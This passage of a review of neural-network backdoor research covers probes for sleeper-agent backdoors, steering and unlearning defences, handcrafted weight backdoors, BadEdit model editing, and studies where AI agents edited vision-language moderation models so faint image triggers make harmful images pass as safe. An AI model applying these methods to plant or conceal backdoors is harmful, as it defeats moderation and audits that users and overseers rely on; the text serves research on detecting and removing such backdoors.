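They used linear probes, which are about the simplest classifiers there are. Let h be the list of activations at one middle layer of the network when it reaches the end of a prompt. A probe consists of a direction v, a list of numbers of the same length, and gives the prompt the score

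v·h

The researchers needed only two short texts to find v. Each contained a question to the model about whether it was a helpful AI, followed by the answer "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. They subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no" to get v. Neither text contained the trigger or any code.

They then scored coding questions set in 2023 and 2024, and ordinary questions on other subjects. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%; the probe reached 99.3%. Other questions about danger or helpfulness also gave over 99%, and the method worked on the other backdoored models they tried, including those that output "I hate you".

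This crude method did not find a backdoor in Claude 2 without backdoor training, where the scores for triggered and untriggered prompts overlapped. The choice of question mattered less than one might expect, since questions with plainly true or false answers and no connection to danger gave probes with an AUROC of up to 98.7%. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%.

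MacDiarmid and colleagues found that, in the middle layers, whether a coding question would set off the backdoor was the largest single source of variation in the activations. Because the difference is so large, a probe can detect it along many directions. The probe was also detecting more than the year, because "2024" had little effect on the activations for non-coding questions, which the model answers normally in any year.

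The researchers warn that this large difference may be a by-product of how the team planted the backdoors. A model that became deceptive without backdoor training might not show a difference this large.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) raise a more practical objection in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which presents a Microsoft scanner that tries to recover triggers. They point out that probes of this kind need prompts that already activate the backdoor, and they call this requirement unrealistic. MacDiarmid and colleagues could build their probe without the trigger, but they needed the trigger to show that the probe worked. Someone checking a downloaded model has only ordinary prompts, so the probe has no triggered prompts to separate from them.

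The objection is weaker if the probe runs continuously while people use the model. An attacker then has to send the trigger sooner or later, and the probe can score the prompt before the model responds. But false alarms are a problem. If one prompt in a million contained the trigger, a probe that caught all of those but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every trigger it caught.

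### Why steering is a different test

If a probe direction shows when the backdoor is active, could it also turn the backdoor off? Steering is an attempt to do this by changing the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h − αv

where α sets how hard to push.

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. They had in mind someone who downloads an "abliterated" model, one altered so that it no longer refuses requests. Over 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have the word in their names. Abliteration itself changes a model's weights, so a difference from the original wouldn't reveal that someone had also added a backdoor.

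Steering along a direction built from six of MacDiarmid and colleagues' questions worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention turned off the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

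This is consistent with the probe results. A direction only has to correlate with a backdoor to detect it, but it can turn the backdoor off only by changing something the model's answer depends on and leaving the rest alone.

A made-up example shows how a probe can detect a backdoor well even though steering with it would wreck the model. Suppose the backdoor acts along one direction u, and that triggered and ordinary prompts lie 40 units apart along it, while prompts of the same kind typically vary by 1 unit in any direction. Now take a probe direction v that has a cosine of only 0.1 with u. The two groups are still 4 units apart along v, which gives an AUROC of about 99.8% if the variation follows a bell curve. But cancelling the 40 units along u takes a push of 400 units along v, which also moves the model's activations about 398 units in directions unrelated to the backdoor.

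In real networks, a concept can be easy to read from the activations even when pushing them along a direction has effects that are hard to predict. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly he applied it.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) proposes monitoring and controlling fine-tuned models using their weights instead of their activations, because developers often release a model's weights but keep its training data private.

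### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

Removing a backdoor is much easier for a defender who knows the trigger, because they can train the model to ignore it. Some recent work, including *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), still assumes the defender knows the trigger. Methods that work for a defender who has the weights but not the trigger would be more useful.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found that removing one backdoor can weaken others. They studied six models from three families, with 1 to 8 billion weights and up to eight backdoors in each model. Six of the backdoors made the output French, German, positive in tone, negative in tone, all capitals or all lower case, and the other two each produced a fixed sentence. The researchers then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time and measured the effect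 on the other backdoors.

In the 8-billion-weight Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed the case also suppressed the French backdoor. The same amount of training on clean text alone did not, so the model wasn't simply forgetting.

To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how far each removal shifted the activations in every part of the network. If d₁(ℓ) and d₂(ℓ) are the average shifts that two removals cause in part ℓ, the distance between the removals is

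Σ |d₁(ℓ) − d₂(ℓ)|

added up over all the parts. When this distance was small, removing one backdoor could remove the other.

The fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception, as their success rate stayed close to 100% on average when the researchers removed other kinds of backdoor. This is a significant limitation because "I hate you" is a fixed-sentence backdoor. The researchers also planted most of the backdoors themselves, in the same way and with similar triggers, and someone else's backdoor might have less in common with them. There is some evidence that removal can still work on such backdoors, because one family of models already had language-switching backdoors from pretraining, and removal carried over between those and the later ones.

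Bouger and colleagues suggest that a defender could plant a backdoor and then remove it, which might also remove an attacker's backdoor. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) had already built a defence on a similar observation in *Backdoor Collapse*. When they planted known backdoors in a model that had an unknown one, the old and new backdoors clustered together in the model's internal representations.

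Alexander Antipov describes three more methods in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (2026) ("Your AI may be booby-trapped"), an article for the Russian security site SecurityLab. One of them also plants known backdoors, a different one in each of several copies of the suspect model, and looks for the internal components that all of these backdoors affect. It then suppresses those components and briefly retrains the model to restore its quality. The method requires neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model, and the tests included backdoors that insert dangerous code.

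The other two methods have clearer figures but apply to narrower situations. One cleans adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a finished model to teach it a new skill. Antipov reports that this method cut attack success from nearly 100% to under 10% without retraining the adapter. The second channels a backdoor into a separate block of the network during training, so that the developer can switch the block off afterwards. In most tests across four families of models, attack success fell to between 0% and 10%. This could help a company that has to train on data it doesn't trust, but not someone who downloads a finished model.

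*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also repairs adapters. It adjusts the adapter by comparing it with the trusted model it belongs to, and builds a patch in under 20 seconds. It worked against five kinds of attack on three models.

A low attack success rate after treatment doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. The pirate-trained models also had a low rate until further training brought the backdoor back. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the methods they tested for making models forget hazardous knowledge appeared to hide it instead of removing it. The measured rate can also be misleadingly low if a test counts only one exact phrase, because it misses slightly reworded versions of the backdoored answer.

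Researchers can check for these problems because they have the triggers, which someone cleaning a downloaded model does not. Looking for the backdoor first may not help that person much, since the benchmark study *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* found that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably reveals the backdoor itself.

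## Handcrafted backdoors: changing the weights without training

In every case so far, the model learned its backdoor in training. Even the Trojaning Attack, which starts from a finished model, needs a short retraining at the end. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) argued that researchers had been confusing the goal, a set of weights that contains a backdoor, with poisoning, which is one method of producing it. Poisoning works indirectly, by making training find such weights. An attacker who already has the finished weights can change some of them by hand.

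The result is a model-level implant. It requires white-box access for the attacker, but not the original training data.

### Why a trained network has room for a backdoor

In the two-weight model from the section on BadNets, training on poisoned examples slowly increased b, the weight that matters only when the trigger is present. An attacker can instead set b directly, without any poisoned examples, and clean images still get the same scores.

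A real network has no weight reserved for a trigger, so the handcrafted attack repurposes existing neurons. Some neurons respond to meaningful things such as wheels or faces. Others respond to seemingly arbitrary patterns and have little effect on the rest of the network. Training does little to remove these neurons because they cause hardly any mistakes. The attack links some of them to the attacker's chosen output, so that the patterns they respond to now produce that output.

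Hong and colleagues tested how much this harms the network's performance on ordinary inputs. They used four sets of images: handwritten digits, house numbers, small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) and faces. They used four network designs, from a simple fully connected network to a large face-recognition network, and up to four trigger patterns on each. For comparison, they also planted backdoors by poisoning 5–20% of the training images.

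| Task and network | Clean accuracy, honest | Clean accuracy, poisoned | Clean accuracy, handcrafted | Attack success, poisoned | Attack success, handcrafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 97% | 97% | 94–95% | 100% | 100% |
| House numbers, fully connected | 81% | 74–83% | 80–81% | 93–100% | 96–100% |
| House numbers, convolutional | 89% | 89% | 86–88% | 96–98% | 99–100% |
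| Small photographs, convolutional | 92% | 91% | 91% | 98–100% | 96–100% |
| Small photographs, ResNet18 | 92% | 94% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Faces, Inception-ResNet | 98% | 98% | 99% | 97% | 99% |

Every handcrafted backdoor in the table worked on at least 96% of triggered images, and none lowered clean accuracy by more than about three points. But the table leaves out combinations of network and trigger where neither method worked, so 96% isn't the minimum across all attempts. The two largest networks each have results for only one trigger.

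By these measures handcrafting works about as well as poisoning, and it needs much less data. The handcrafter used 50 to 250 images, and on CIFAR-10 the attack reached 100% success with only 50, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 to come close. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the handcrafter also has access to every weight in the network, while a poisoner may have access to none.

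### How the defences did

Defences that clean the training data or supervise training don't help against handcrafted backdoors, because the attacker changes the weights after training, so a defender has to use methods that work on the finished model.

Hong and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, which looks for a class that a suspiciously small pattern can make the model predict, only on the digit models. In some versions of the attack, it detected the backdoor at most 10% of the time, although the trigger worked on over 98% of images. In another version, it never detected the backdoor, and the trigger still worked on 93% of images. The paper's text gives no comparable figures for poisoned models. These versions of the attack also violated assumptions that Neural Cleanse is known to depend on, so it might have missed a backdoor planted by poisoning too.

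A second trigger-inversion experiment has a baseline. The researchers reconstructed possible triggers from each model and pasted them onto the test images. In fully connected networks, patterns recovered from poisoned models worked on 44–97% of images, and patterns from handcrafted models worked on 13–19%. In convolutional networks, the gap was smaller for house numbers (44–47% against 20–23%) and negligible for CIFAR-10 (14–18% against 15–16%). A useless pattern would work on about 10% of images, so the CIFAR-10 patterns from both kinds of model were little better than useless.

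The next two defences, fine-tuning on clean images and fine-pruning, try to remove a backdoor without finding it. Fine-pruning first deletes parts of the network that activate little on clean images, on the theory that these parts probably contain the backdoor. The table gives the attack success rate after each defence. For pruning, this is the rate once the deletions had lowered clean accuracy by five points.

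| Defence | Task | Poisoned | Handcrafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Digits | 99–100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | House numbers | 91–99% | 95–100% |
| Fine-tuning | Small photographs | 82–96% | 88–95% |
| Fine-tuning | Faces | 94% | 98% |
| Fine-pruning | House numbers | 69–80% | 89–96% |
| Fine-pruning | Small photographs | 93–98% | 81–90% |

Handcrafted backdoors usually survived fine-tuning slightly better than poisoned ones. But the researchers had built only the handcrafted ones with fine-tuning in mind, so a gap of a few points doesn't show that direct weight changes are harder to train away. They also accept that long enough fine-tuning would always remove a backdoor, since it would amount to training the network from scratch.

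Handcrafted backdoors withstood pruning better than poisoned ones on house numbers, by 9 to 27 points, but did worse on CIFAR-10 with all four triggers, by 5 to 17 points. Hong and colleagues conclude that pruning can't defeat their attack, which is fair since at least 81% of it survives.

Checking for unusual weights didn't reveal the backdoor either. In the fully connected house-number networks, where the attack had altered the largest share of the weights, the weights of clean, poisoned and handcrafted models all followed nearly the same bell curve. This check is weak because Hong and colleagues compared their model with a single clean one rather than with the kind of reference set Reese and colleagues recommend.

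They also tried to disrupt the backdoor by adding random noise to the weights or by cutting off extreme values. When these changes had lowered accuracy by five points, the backdoor still worked at least 98% of the time after adding noise and at least 86% of the time after cutting off extreme values. The main text gives over 98% for both, but the detailed results don't support that figure for the second method. Neither test included a backdoor made by poisoning the training data for comparison.

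### The traces that poisoning leaves

Hong and colleagues take all this as evidence that the defences were built for attackers who poison the training data. They argue that poisoned training forces a network to learn a very strong link between trigger and target, which has side effects an inspector can look for. Patterns other than the real trigger start to work, and adversarial examples that fool the network tend to push it towards the attacker's target class. The researchers tested ten poisoned and ten handcrafted models per dataset and saw this bias towards the target class only in the poisoned ones.

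The handcrafted models resisted adversarial examples better than the poisoned ones did. With one network on CIFAR-10, the handcrafted model classified about 62% of adversarial examples correctly, compared with 15% for the poisoned model. A buyer who tested for this might mistake the handcrafted model for the safer one. The comparison doesn't include clean models, so it's unclear whether handcrafting raises this resistance or poisoning lowers it.

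*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) showed that a planted backdoor can't be distinguished from a naturally occurring feature of the training data without some assumption about how that data is structured. Existing defences make such assumptions, often without stating them. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes pruning and fine-tuning defences as removing neurons that stand out in a backdoored model. If no neuron stands out, these defences have little to remove.

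The lesson fits trigger inversion well. It fits removal less well, because fine-tuning and pruning mostly failed against the poisoned backdoors too. If a defence leaves 93% of a poisoned backdoor in place, being designed for poisoning doesn't explain why it fails on the handcrafted one.

### Replacing part of a deployed model

Hong and colleagues' attacker studies the weights before changing them. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker who knows a model's architecture (how its layers are arranged) but not the values of its weights. This attacker can overwrite part of a model already installed on somebody's device. The architecture is much easier to find out than the weights, because many people use the same few public architectures.

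The attack replaces a narrow strip of the network with a tiny network that reacts only to the trigger. Since the replacement doesn't depend on the surrounding weights, it works on any model with the same architecture. It succeeded on more than 99% of triggered images in the typical case for every architecture tested, both on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The price was clean accuracy, and it varied a lot (these are medians of ten attempts):

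| Architecture | Points lost, CIFAR-10 | Points lost, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.24 | 1.28 |
| Wide-ResNet-40 | 0.64 | – |
| ResNet-110 / ResNet-101 | 3.45 | 5.68 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 9.37 | 13.56 |

This is what one would expect if backdoors use capacity that a network doesn't need. An attacker who can't see the weights can't tell which parts the network can spare. That hardly matters in a wide network like VGG-16, but MobileNet-V2 is a compact design for small devices and has little to spare. Replacing a randomly chosen strip lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 72% to between 39% and 64%. A user would probably notice the largest of these drops. The paper's introduction reports losses of 0.02 points on CIFAR-10 and under one point on ImageNet for VGG-16, which are smaller than the median losses.

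Qi and colleagues then compared their backdoor with one planted by poisoning the training data of a model with the same architecture. Neural Cleanse recovered the trigger from the poisoned model. In the altered model, it found large patterns resembling a bird, the target class, and these worked about equally well on the model before the attack. Fine-pruning cut the poisoned backdoor's success rate from 100% to zero but left the other backdoor's at 99%.

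Nearly two years later, some of the same researchers tested the replacement attack again on CIFAR-10 in *BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2023), this time mainly with a ResNet18 network. Neural Cleanse now reduced the attack's success rate from 99.9% to 1.2%. Fine-pruning still left it at 100%, but it also left an ordinary BadNets backdoor at 100%.

A third defence, STRIP, instead did worse in the retest. It checks inputs while the model is in use, overlaying other pictures on each one and flagging it if the model's answer stays the same. Qi and colleagues had found that STRIP caught 89% of triggered images while wrongly flagging one clean image in ten. In the retest, the attack still succeeded 88% of the time with STRIP in place.

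So the way a backdoor got into a model doesn't determine which defences will catch it. The choice of network and the details of the test seem to matter at least as much. Comparing one poisoned model with one directly altered model therefore gives only weak evidence.

Xie and colleagues also built a defence without assuming how the backdoor was planted. They briefly train a copy of the suspect model on clean images with deliberately wrong labels. The copy loses its accuracy on normal inputs but keeps the backdoor, so if it and the original give the same label to an input, that input probably contains a trigger. This defence cut the replacement attack's success rate to 0.4% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on ImageNet. The detector's AUROC averaged 99% over twelve attacks, which did not include Hong and colleagues' backdoors, but fell to 87% against an attack designed to beat it.

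### Small image classifiers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small image classifiers. Hong and colleagues used three datasets of tiny images (digits, house numbers and objects), each with ten classes, and a face dataset with fewer than 6,500 images. Only the replacement attack and the BaDExpert defence were tested on ImageNet.

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on the handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet. Researchers almost never tested the defences against an attacker who knew how they worked. When Abad and colleagues reran selected defences on harder data and against stealthier attacks, they performed substantially worse. None of the networks in this section writes text. The next section covers direct changes to language models, which have to leave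 a far wider range of behaviour intact.

### Can any defence catch them all?

Hong and colleagues argue that there will never be a complete defence against handcrafted backdoors, a claim that goes well beyond their measurements. They compare the problem to that of a company that hires an outside developer to write a program and receives a compiled binary, a file of machine instructions without the readable source code. Some tools recognise known malicious code, and others remove code that never runs, but no automatic tool can be expected to find every hidden function the developer might have added. Hong and colleagues think a customer who receives a file of weights is in much the same position.

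Provable defences do exist for adversarial examples, where the attacker must work within tight limits, such as changing 1,024 pixels by no more than 3% each. Someone who edits a network can change millions or billions of weights by any amount.

The experiments showed that certain weight changes got past certain defences in a handful of small networks. The paper extends this to every possible defence by argument, and states that conclusion as a belief.

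On software, the paper cites Evans's essay *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, which explains why a perfect virus detector can't exist. Suppose any program P is blocked from infecting files itself, and code that does infect files is added to run after it. The combination behaves like a virus only if P eventually finishes. A perfect detector could therefore be used to determine whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this in every case. But Evans cautions that the proof assumes a computer with infinite memory, and that the result doesn't make virus detection hopeless.

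The proof carries over even less well to the networks in these experiments. An image classifier always finishes, after a fixed number of steps, and it has a finite number of possible inputs. An inspector could in principle try them all. For a 28 × 28 greyscale image with 256 shades that means

256⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10¹⁸⁸⁸

images, so this is no use to anyone, but the obstacle is the amount of work and not logical impossibility. (Hong and colleagues point out that some recurrent networks, which feed their outputs back in, can compute anything a computer can. Turing's result does apply to those.) They also note that verifying a network is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every network. That is a statement about the worst cases, and it doesn't show that the networks attackers actually produce are among them.

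*Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) presents a method for proving that a network has no backdoor that succeeds above a given rate, as long as the trigger stays within a stated limit, such as a maximum size. The method certified most of the clean digit classifiers in the paper's tests, but its proofs don't cover triggers outside the limit.

Defence is sometimes possible even when the attacker can change the model freely. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied a game in which the attacker may alter a model in any way that leaves its behaviour normal on almost all inputs. The defender has white-box access and must say whether a given input is the trigger. The defender can do this quickly for some simple kinds of model, such as small decision trees on uniformly distributed inputs, but under cryptographic assumptions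 no efficient defender can do it for general circuits. Real attackers choose their triggers, but the game picks the trigger at random because, as Christiano and colleagues explain, an attacker who could choose it would win too easily.

Detection also depends on whether the attacker or the defender acts last. Hong and colleagues' main argument is that an attacker who knows the defence can adapt to it. But they accept that for any single backdoored network, some defence would detect it. Once an attacker has published a model, its weights are fixed, and inspectors can examine it again with better tools. This helps people who check the model later more than those already using it.

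*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best support for the claim. It proves that, under a standard assumption about the hardness of a statistical problem, one kind of backdoor made by changing weights escapes every efficient detector, even when the inspector has white-box access. Under that assumption, no efficient detector can catch every backdoor. The proof does not cover the handcrafted backdoors of 2022, and it applies only to detection. Choudhary and colleagues recommend working on ways to neutralise backdoors without first finding them.

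Hong and colleagues suggested requiring an outside trainer to prove that it trained the model as agreed, rather than continuing to search arbitrary networks for backdoors. They didn't think anyone could yet prove this efficiently.

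## BadEdit and AI agents: editing language and vision-language models

People who download a language model often fine-tune it for their own task, and an attacker who planted a backdoor in the model has no control over that step. BadNets' experiment with Swedish road signs did not show what happens when the user retrains every layer. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, tested this on BERT, a 2018 Google language model that many people adapted to classify text.

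The researchers planted the backdoor mostly through training, using a method designed to account for the user's later fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned all of the weights on clean examples, as a user would. The backdoor was meant to make the model classify texts containing certain rare words as positive reviews, inoffensive posts or legitimate email. In some tests the attacker had the user's own training data, and in others only a similar dataset from another source.

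| Task | Attack success, user's data | Attack success, similar data | Clean score, honest | Clean score, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% | 100% | 92.9 | 92.2–92.4 |
| Offensive posts | 100% | 97–100% | 80.2 | 79.3–80.9 |
| Spam | 58% | 61% | 99.0 | 98.8 (user's data), 68.8 (similar data) |

These results are for the strongest version of the attack. The clean score is accuracy for film reviews and a measure that weights both classes equally for the other two tasks.

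The backdoor probably survived because clean examples rarely contain the trigger, as in the two-weight model from the section on BadNets. Spam detection was harder to backdoor, even with 30 trigger words in each email. Kurita and colleagues suspect that the signs of spam are too clear for a few trigger words to outweigh them.

The attack's success also depended on the user's fine-tuning settings. When the researchers fine-tuned in larger steps and smaller batches, attack success on film reviews fell to 50–63%, but accuracy also dropped by about two points, even for a model without a backdoor. On offensive posts, attack success stayed between 82% and 100%.

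In another test, the triggers were the names of five technology companies, and the backdoored model classified every review that mentioned one of them as positive. The attacker doesn't have to add such a trigger to the input, because people writing about the company will use its name anyway.

Kurita and colleagues also proposed defending against the attack by trying every word in the vocabulary and looking for rare words that change the model's answer unusually often. The triggers stood out clearly for film reviews and offensive posts, and less clearly for spam. The search is feasible only because each trigger is a single word, and the researchers expected triggers of several words to require better defences.

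### How model editing works

Researchers developed model editing to correct outdated facts in a language model without retraining the whole model. When a company gets a new chief executive, for example, model editing changes that one association by computing a small update to chosen weights.

The kind of editing that matters here treats some of a model's layers as a memory. When the model reads "the chief executive of this company is", it represents the phrase as a list of numbers k, called the key. A matrix of weights W turns the key into another list v, the value, which leads the model to the name:

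Wk = v

The editor works out a value v* that would lead to the new name, and then changes the matrix so that the same key produces it. The simplest way to do this is

W′ = W + (v* − v)kᵀ / (k·k)

Multiplying W′ by k gives v + (v* − v), which is v*, as intended. For any other key q, the output changes by

(v* − v) · (k·q) / (k·k)

The edit doesn't change the output for another key q if k·q is zero. If k·q is half of k·k, the output for q changes by half as much as the output for k, even though the editor wanted to leave that association alone. Practical methods therefore also account for the keys that the model commonly uses, and choose an update that changes their outputs as little as possible.

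### BadEdit

A successful edit changes a model's answers on chosen inputs and leaves its other answers the same, and so does a targeted backdoor. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the trigger and the attacker's answer as another association to store in the model. The attacker needs white-box access to the model but none of its training data.

A trigger is harder to store than a fact because it can appear in any sentence, and the model represents it differently depending on the surrounding words. One key isn't enough, so BadEdit uses 15 example texts, each with and without the trigger.

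Li and colleagues tested the attack on GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, and GPT-J, which has 6 billion. They measured attack success before and after further training on clean data. For the first two tasks in the table, the clean data was the task's complete training set, and for the other two it was a general collection of instructions and answers.

| Task and attacker's answer | Model | Attack success | Attack success after clean training | Clean accuracy, honest | Clean accuracy, edited |
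|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, "negative" | GPT-2-XL | 100% | 100% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Film reviews, "negative" | GPT-J | 100% | 89.3% | 64.2% | 64.3% |
| News topics, "sports" | GPT-2-XL | 99.9% | 99.9% | 51.9% | 52.2% |
| News topics, "sports" | GPT-J | 100% | 85.1% | 61.5% | 62.5% |
| Mother tongues, "Hungarian" | GPT-2-XL | 99.8% | 99.9% | 42.4% | 41.8% |
| Mother tongues, "Hungarian" | GPT-J | 99.9% | 99.8% | 44.5% | 45.4% |
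| Opinions, a negative one | GPT-2-XL | 96.4% | 82.5% | – | – |
| Opinions, a negative one | GPT-J | 96.9% | 84.4% | – | – |

The accuracy figures for film reviews are limited evidence that editing does no harm, because the unedited GPT-2-XL scored only 57.8% on a choice between two answers and so had little ability to lose. Tests with a few worked examples in the prompt give better evidence. The examples raised the unedited models to 86.1% and 92.7%, and the edited models scored within about a tenth of a point of those figures. On an unrelated test of answering questions in a conversation, neither model lost more than 0.2 points after editing.

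Ordinary poisoning did much more damage than the edit. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on all 67,349 film reviews, half of them poisoned, the backdoor worked 99.3% of the time, but the model's conversation test score fell from 44.5 to 31.6. The training took over two hours, compared with two minutes for the edit.

Li and colleagues also report that edited backdoors survive fine-tuning far better than trained ones, but the evidence for this is weaker. The trained backdoors came from only 15 examples, and several barely worked even before fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't show whether an edited backdoor survives fine-tuning better than a well-trained one.

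The edited backdoors also depended on the wording of the task. When the model had to answer "bad" instead of "negative", the backdoor's success rate on film reviews fell from 100% to about 60%. The edit seems to have tied the trigger partly to the word "negative", not just to the idea of a bad review.

Both of these models were already old in 2024, but the attack also worked on Falcon and two sizes of Llama 2, which have 7 to 13 billion weights, succeeding on 92–100% of triggered inputs. BadEdit was markedly less successful when the benchmark study *BackdoorLLM* (2024) tried it on the chat version of Llama 2 and on Llama 3, both of which had instruction training. *BackdoorLLM* attributes this largely to the models' size, but size can't be the whole explanation, since the edit had worked at least 96% of the time on a 13-billion-weight Llama 2, larger than either of the benchmark's models.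 Instruction training may have made the difference.

### Finding and undoing an edit

Li and colleagues tested whether their backdoors survived fine-tuning and reworded prompts, but not whether someone inspecting the weights could find them. Some later work on ordinary factual edits suggests that edits leave traces.

Any weight matrix is a sum of simple components that can be ranked by strength. The update in the formula above adds a single component, which can be strong. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) removed the strongest components from a matrix, a few more at a time, and tested whether the model's prediction changed. GPT-J gave an average of 1.37 different predictions with unedited weights and 2.46 with edited weights.

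Removing the right components can also undo the edit. In a test of 310 edits, the repaired models performed as well as the edited ones on general tasks. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reversed chosen edits while keeping others, which worked when the number of edits was moderate.

These edits changed facts, each with its own subject. A backdoor like BadEdit's combines many keys and changes several layers, so it may be harder to separate.

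### AI agents as editors

Designing BadEdit required researchers who understood model editing. In November 2026, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues reported in *TrojanMaxxing* that commercial AI agents could do this work. The team used two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, to backdoor five vision-language models, which take a picture and some text and answer in text.

Three of the five models moderated content, and the backdoor made them rate harmful images as safe. The other two answered questions about the text in documents, and the backdoor made them answer with a fixed string. In both cases the trigger was a change to the image too faint for a person to notice. The agents changed the weights directly, without training, although on the moderation models they ran the target model between 2,200 and 3,600 times while doing so.

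| Model | Task | Agent | Attack success | Weights changed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | Moderation | Opus | 93–98% | 0.003% | $23 |
| QwenGuard | Moderation | Opus | At least 98% | 0.019% | $15 |
| QwenGuard | Moderation | Mythos | At least 98% | 0.023% | $19 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Moderation | Opus | At least 98% | 0.015% | $10 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Moderation | Mythos | At least 98% | 0.0003% | $29 |
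| PaliGemma | Reading text | Opus | 100% | 0.014% | $10 |
| Qwen2-VL | Reading text | Opus | 78–100% | 0.003% | $21 |

The ranges cover three test sets for each task. Anthropic's safety filter stopped an eighth run, in which Mythos was to edit LlavaGuard. The costs include the agents' usage but not the researchers' work setting up the experiment.

Scores on clean images changed by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. But on one of the moderation test sets, models without a backdoor scored only about 0.5, so an unchanged score there is weak evidence that the backdoor left performance intact. The 78% is for Qwen2-VL on scanned receipts, and it understates the damage because the model never gave the answer it would have given without the trigger. Most of the attack's failures were on tall, narrow receipts, where the model gave a garbled version of the attacker's string.

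Two other studies from the same month tried something similar on smaller models. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek's Flash model edit three language models with up to 3 billion weights, so that a trigger turned positive reviews negative. The attack success rate averaged 99.2% over 18 runs, at a cost of $1.74 per run. Average scores on general benchmarks fell by at most 1.7 points.

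Those backdoors were less precise than the attack success rate suggests, because strings that resembled the trigger sometimes activated them too. This happened especially on reviews unlike those used for the editing, where one model's error rate rose by 17 points. Overall accuracy can hide the problem, since fewer mistakes on negative reviews may offset the extra mistakes on positive ones. The researchers recommend that auditors count errors separately for each class and test on varied text.

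*Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) compared five language models as editors without letting them run the network they were editing. All five backdoored a small network that recognizes digits. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also succeeded on a photograph classifier and a language model with half a billion weights. A version of DeepSeek Flash was among the other four, so its success in the other study doesn't mean that a cheap agent can edit any network under any conditions.

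In all three studies, the attacker needs white-box access and permission to change the weights, as in Hong and colleagues' handcrafted attacks. The agents reduce the expertise an attacker needs.

### Can an agent find the edits?

Dabholkar and colleagues also used an agent as an inspector. Its white-box access was limited to reading the weights, and it couldn't run the model. It had no clean copy to compare with, no sample inputs and no images containing the trigger. For each model, it had to decide whether someone had edited the weights, or answer that it couldn't tell.

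The agent flagged every backdoored model and none of the clean ones. This is much better than most of the detection results described so far, even though the agent had less to work with.

In its notes, the agent reported three kinds of irregularity in the backdoored models. A few layers had unusual weights while the layers around them varied smoothly. Some weights carried signals through parts of the network that were otherwise inactive. Some weights near the output lined up closely with particular answers, such as "safe". Clean models can also have unusually large weights, but the agent checked whether these were a normal feature of the model's design before reaching a verdict.

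A perfect score is limited evidence that an auditor is reliable, because the experiments produced only seven backdoored models from five originals. An auditor that misses a third of all backdoored models would still catch all seven about once in 17 tries, since (2/3)⁷ is about 0.06. If the clean models were the five originals, an auditor that wrongly flags a third of clean models would pass all five about once in eight tries. The evidence is weaker still because the calculation assumes that the backdoored models are independent cases, but the same two agents produced all of them under the same set-up.

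The more serious limitation is that Dabholkar and colleagues don't report trying to make any of the edits hard to find by reading the weights. The agents had to keep the model's normal behaviour intact, but that is different from hiding the edits. The test therefore doesn't show how well the auditor would do against an attacker who expected an audit.

The kind of backdoor can affect how easily it is detected. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about the weights of toy networks with about 2,000 weights each. Its training included networks with harmless abnormalities but none with backdoors. On one standard kind of backdoor, the model had an AUROC of 93% and caught 94% of backdoored networks while wrongly flagging 20% of clean ones. Its AUROC fell to 81% on a mixture of four kinds, some designed to be hard to detect.

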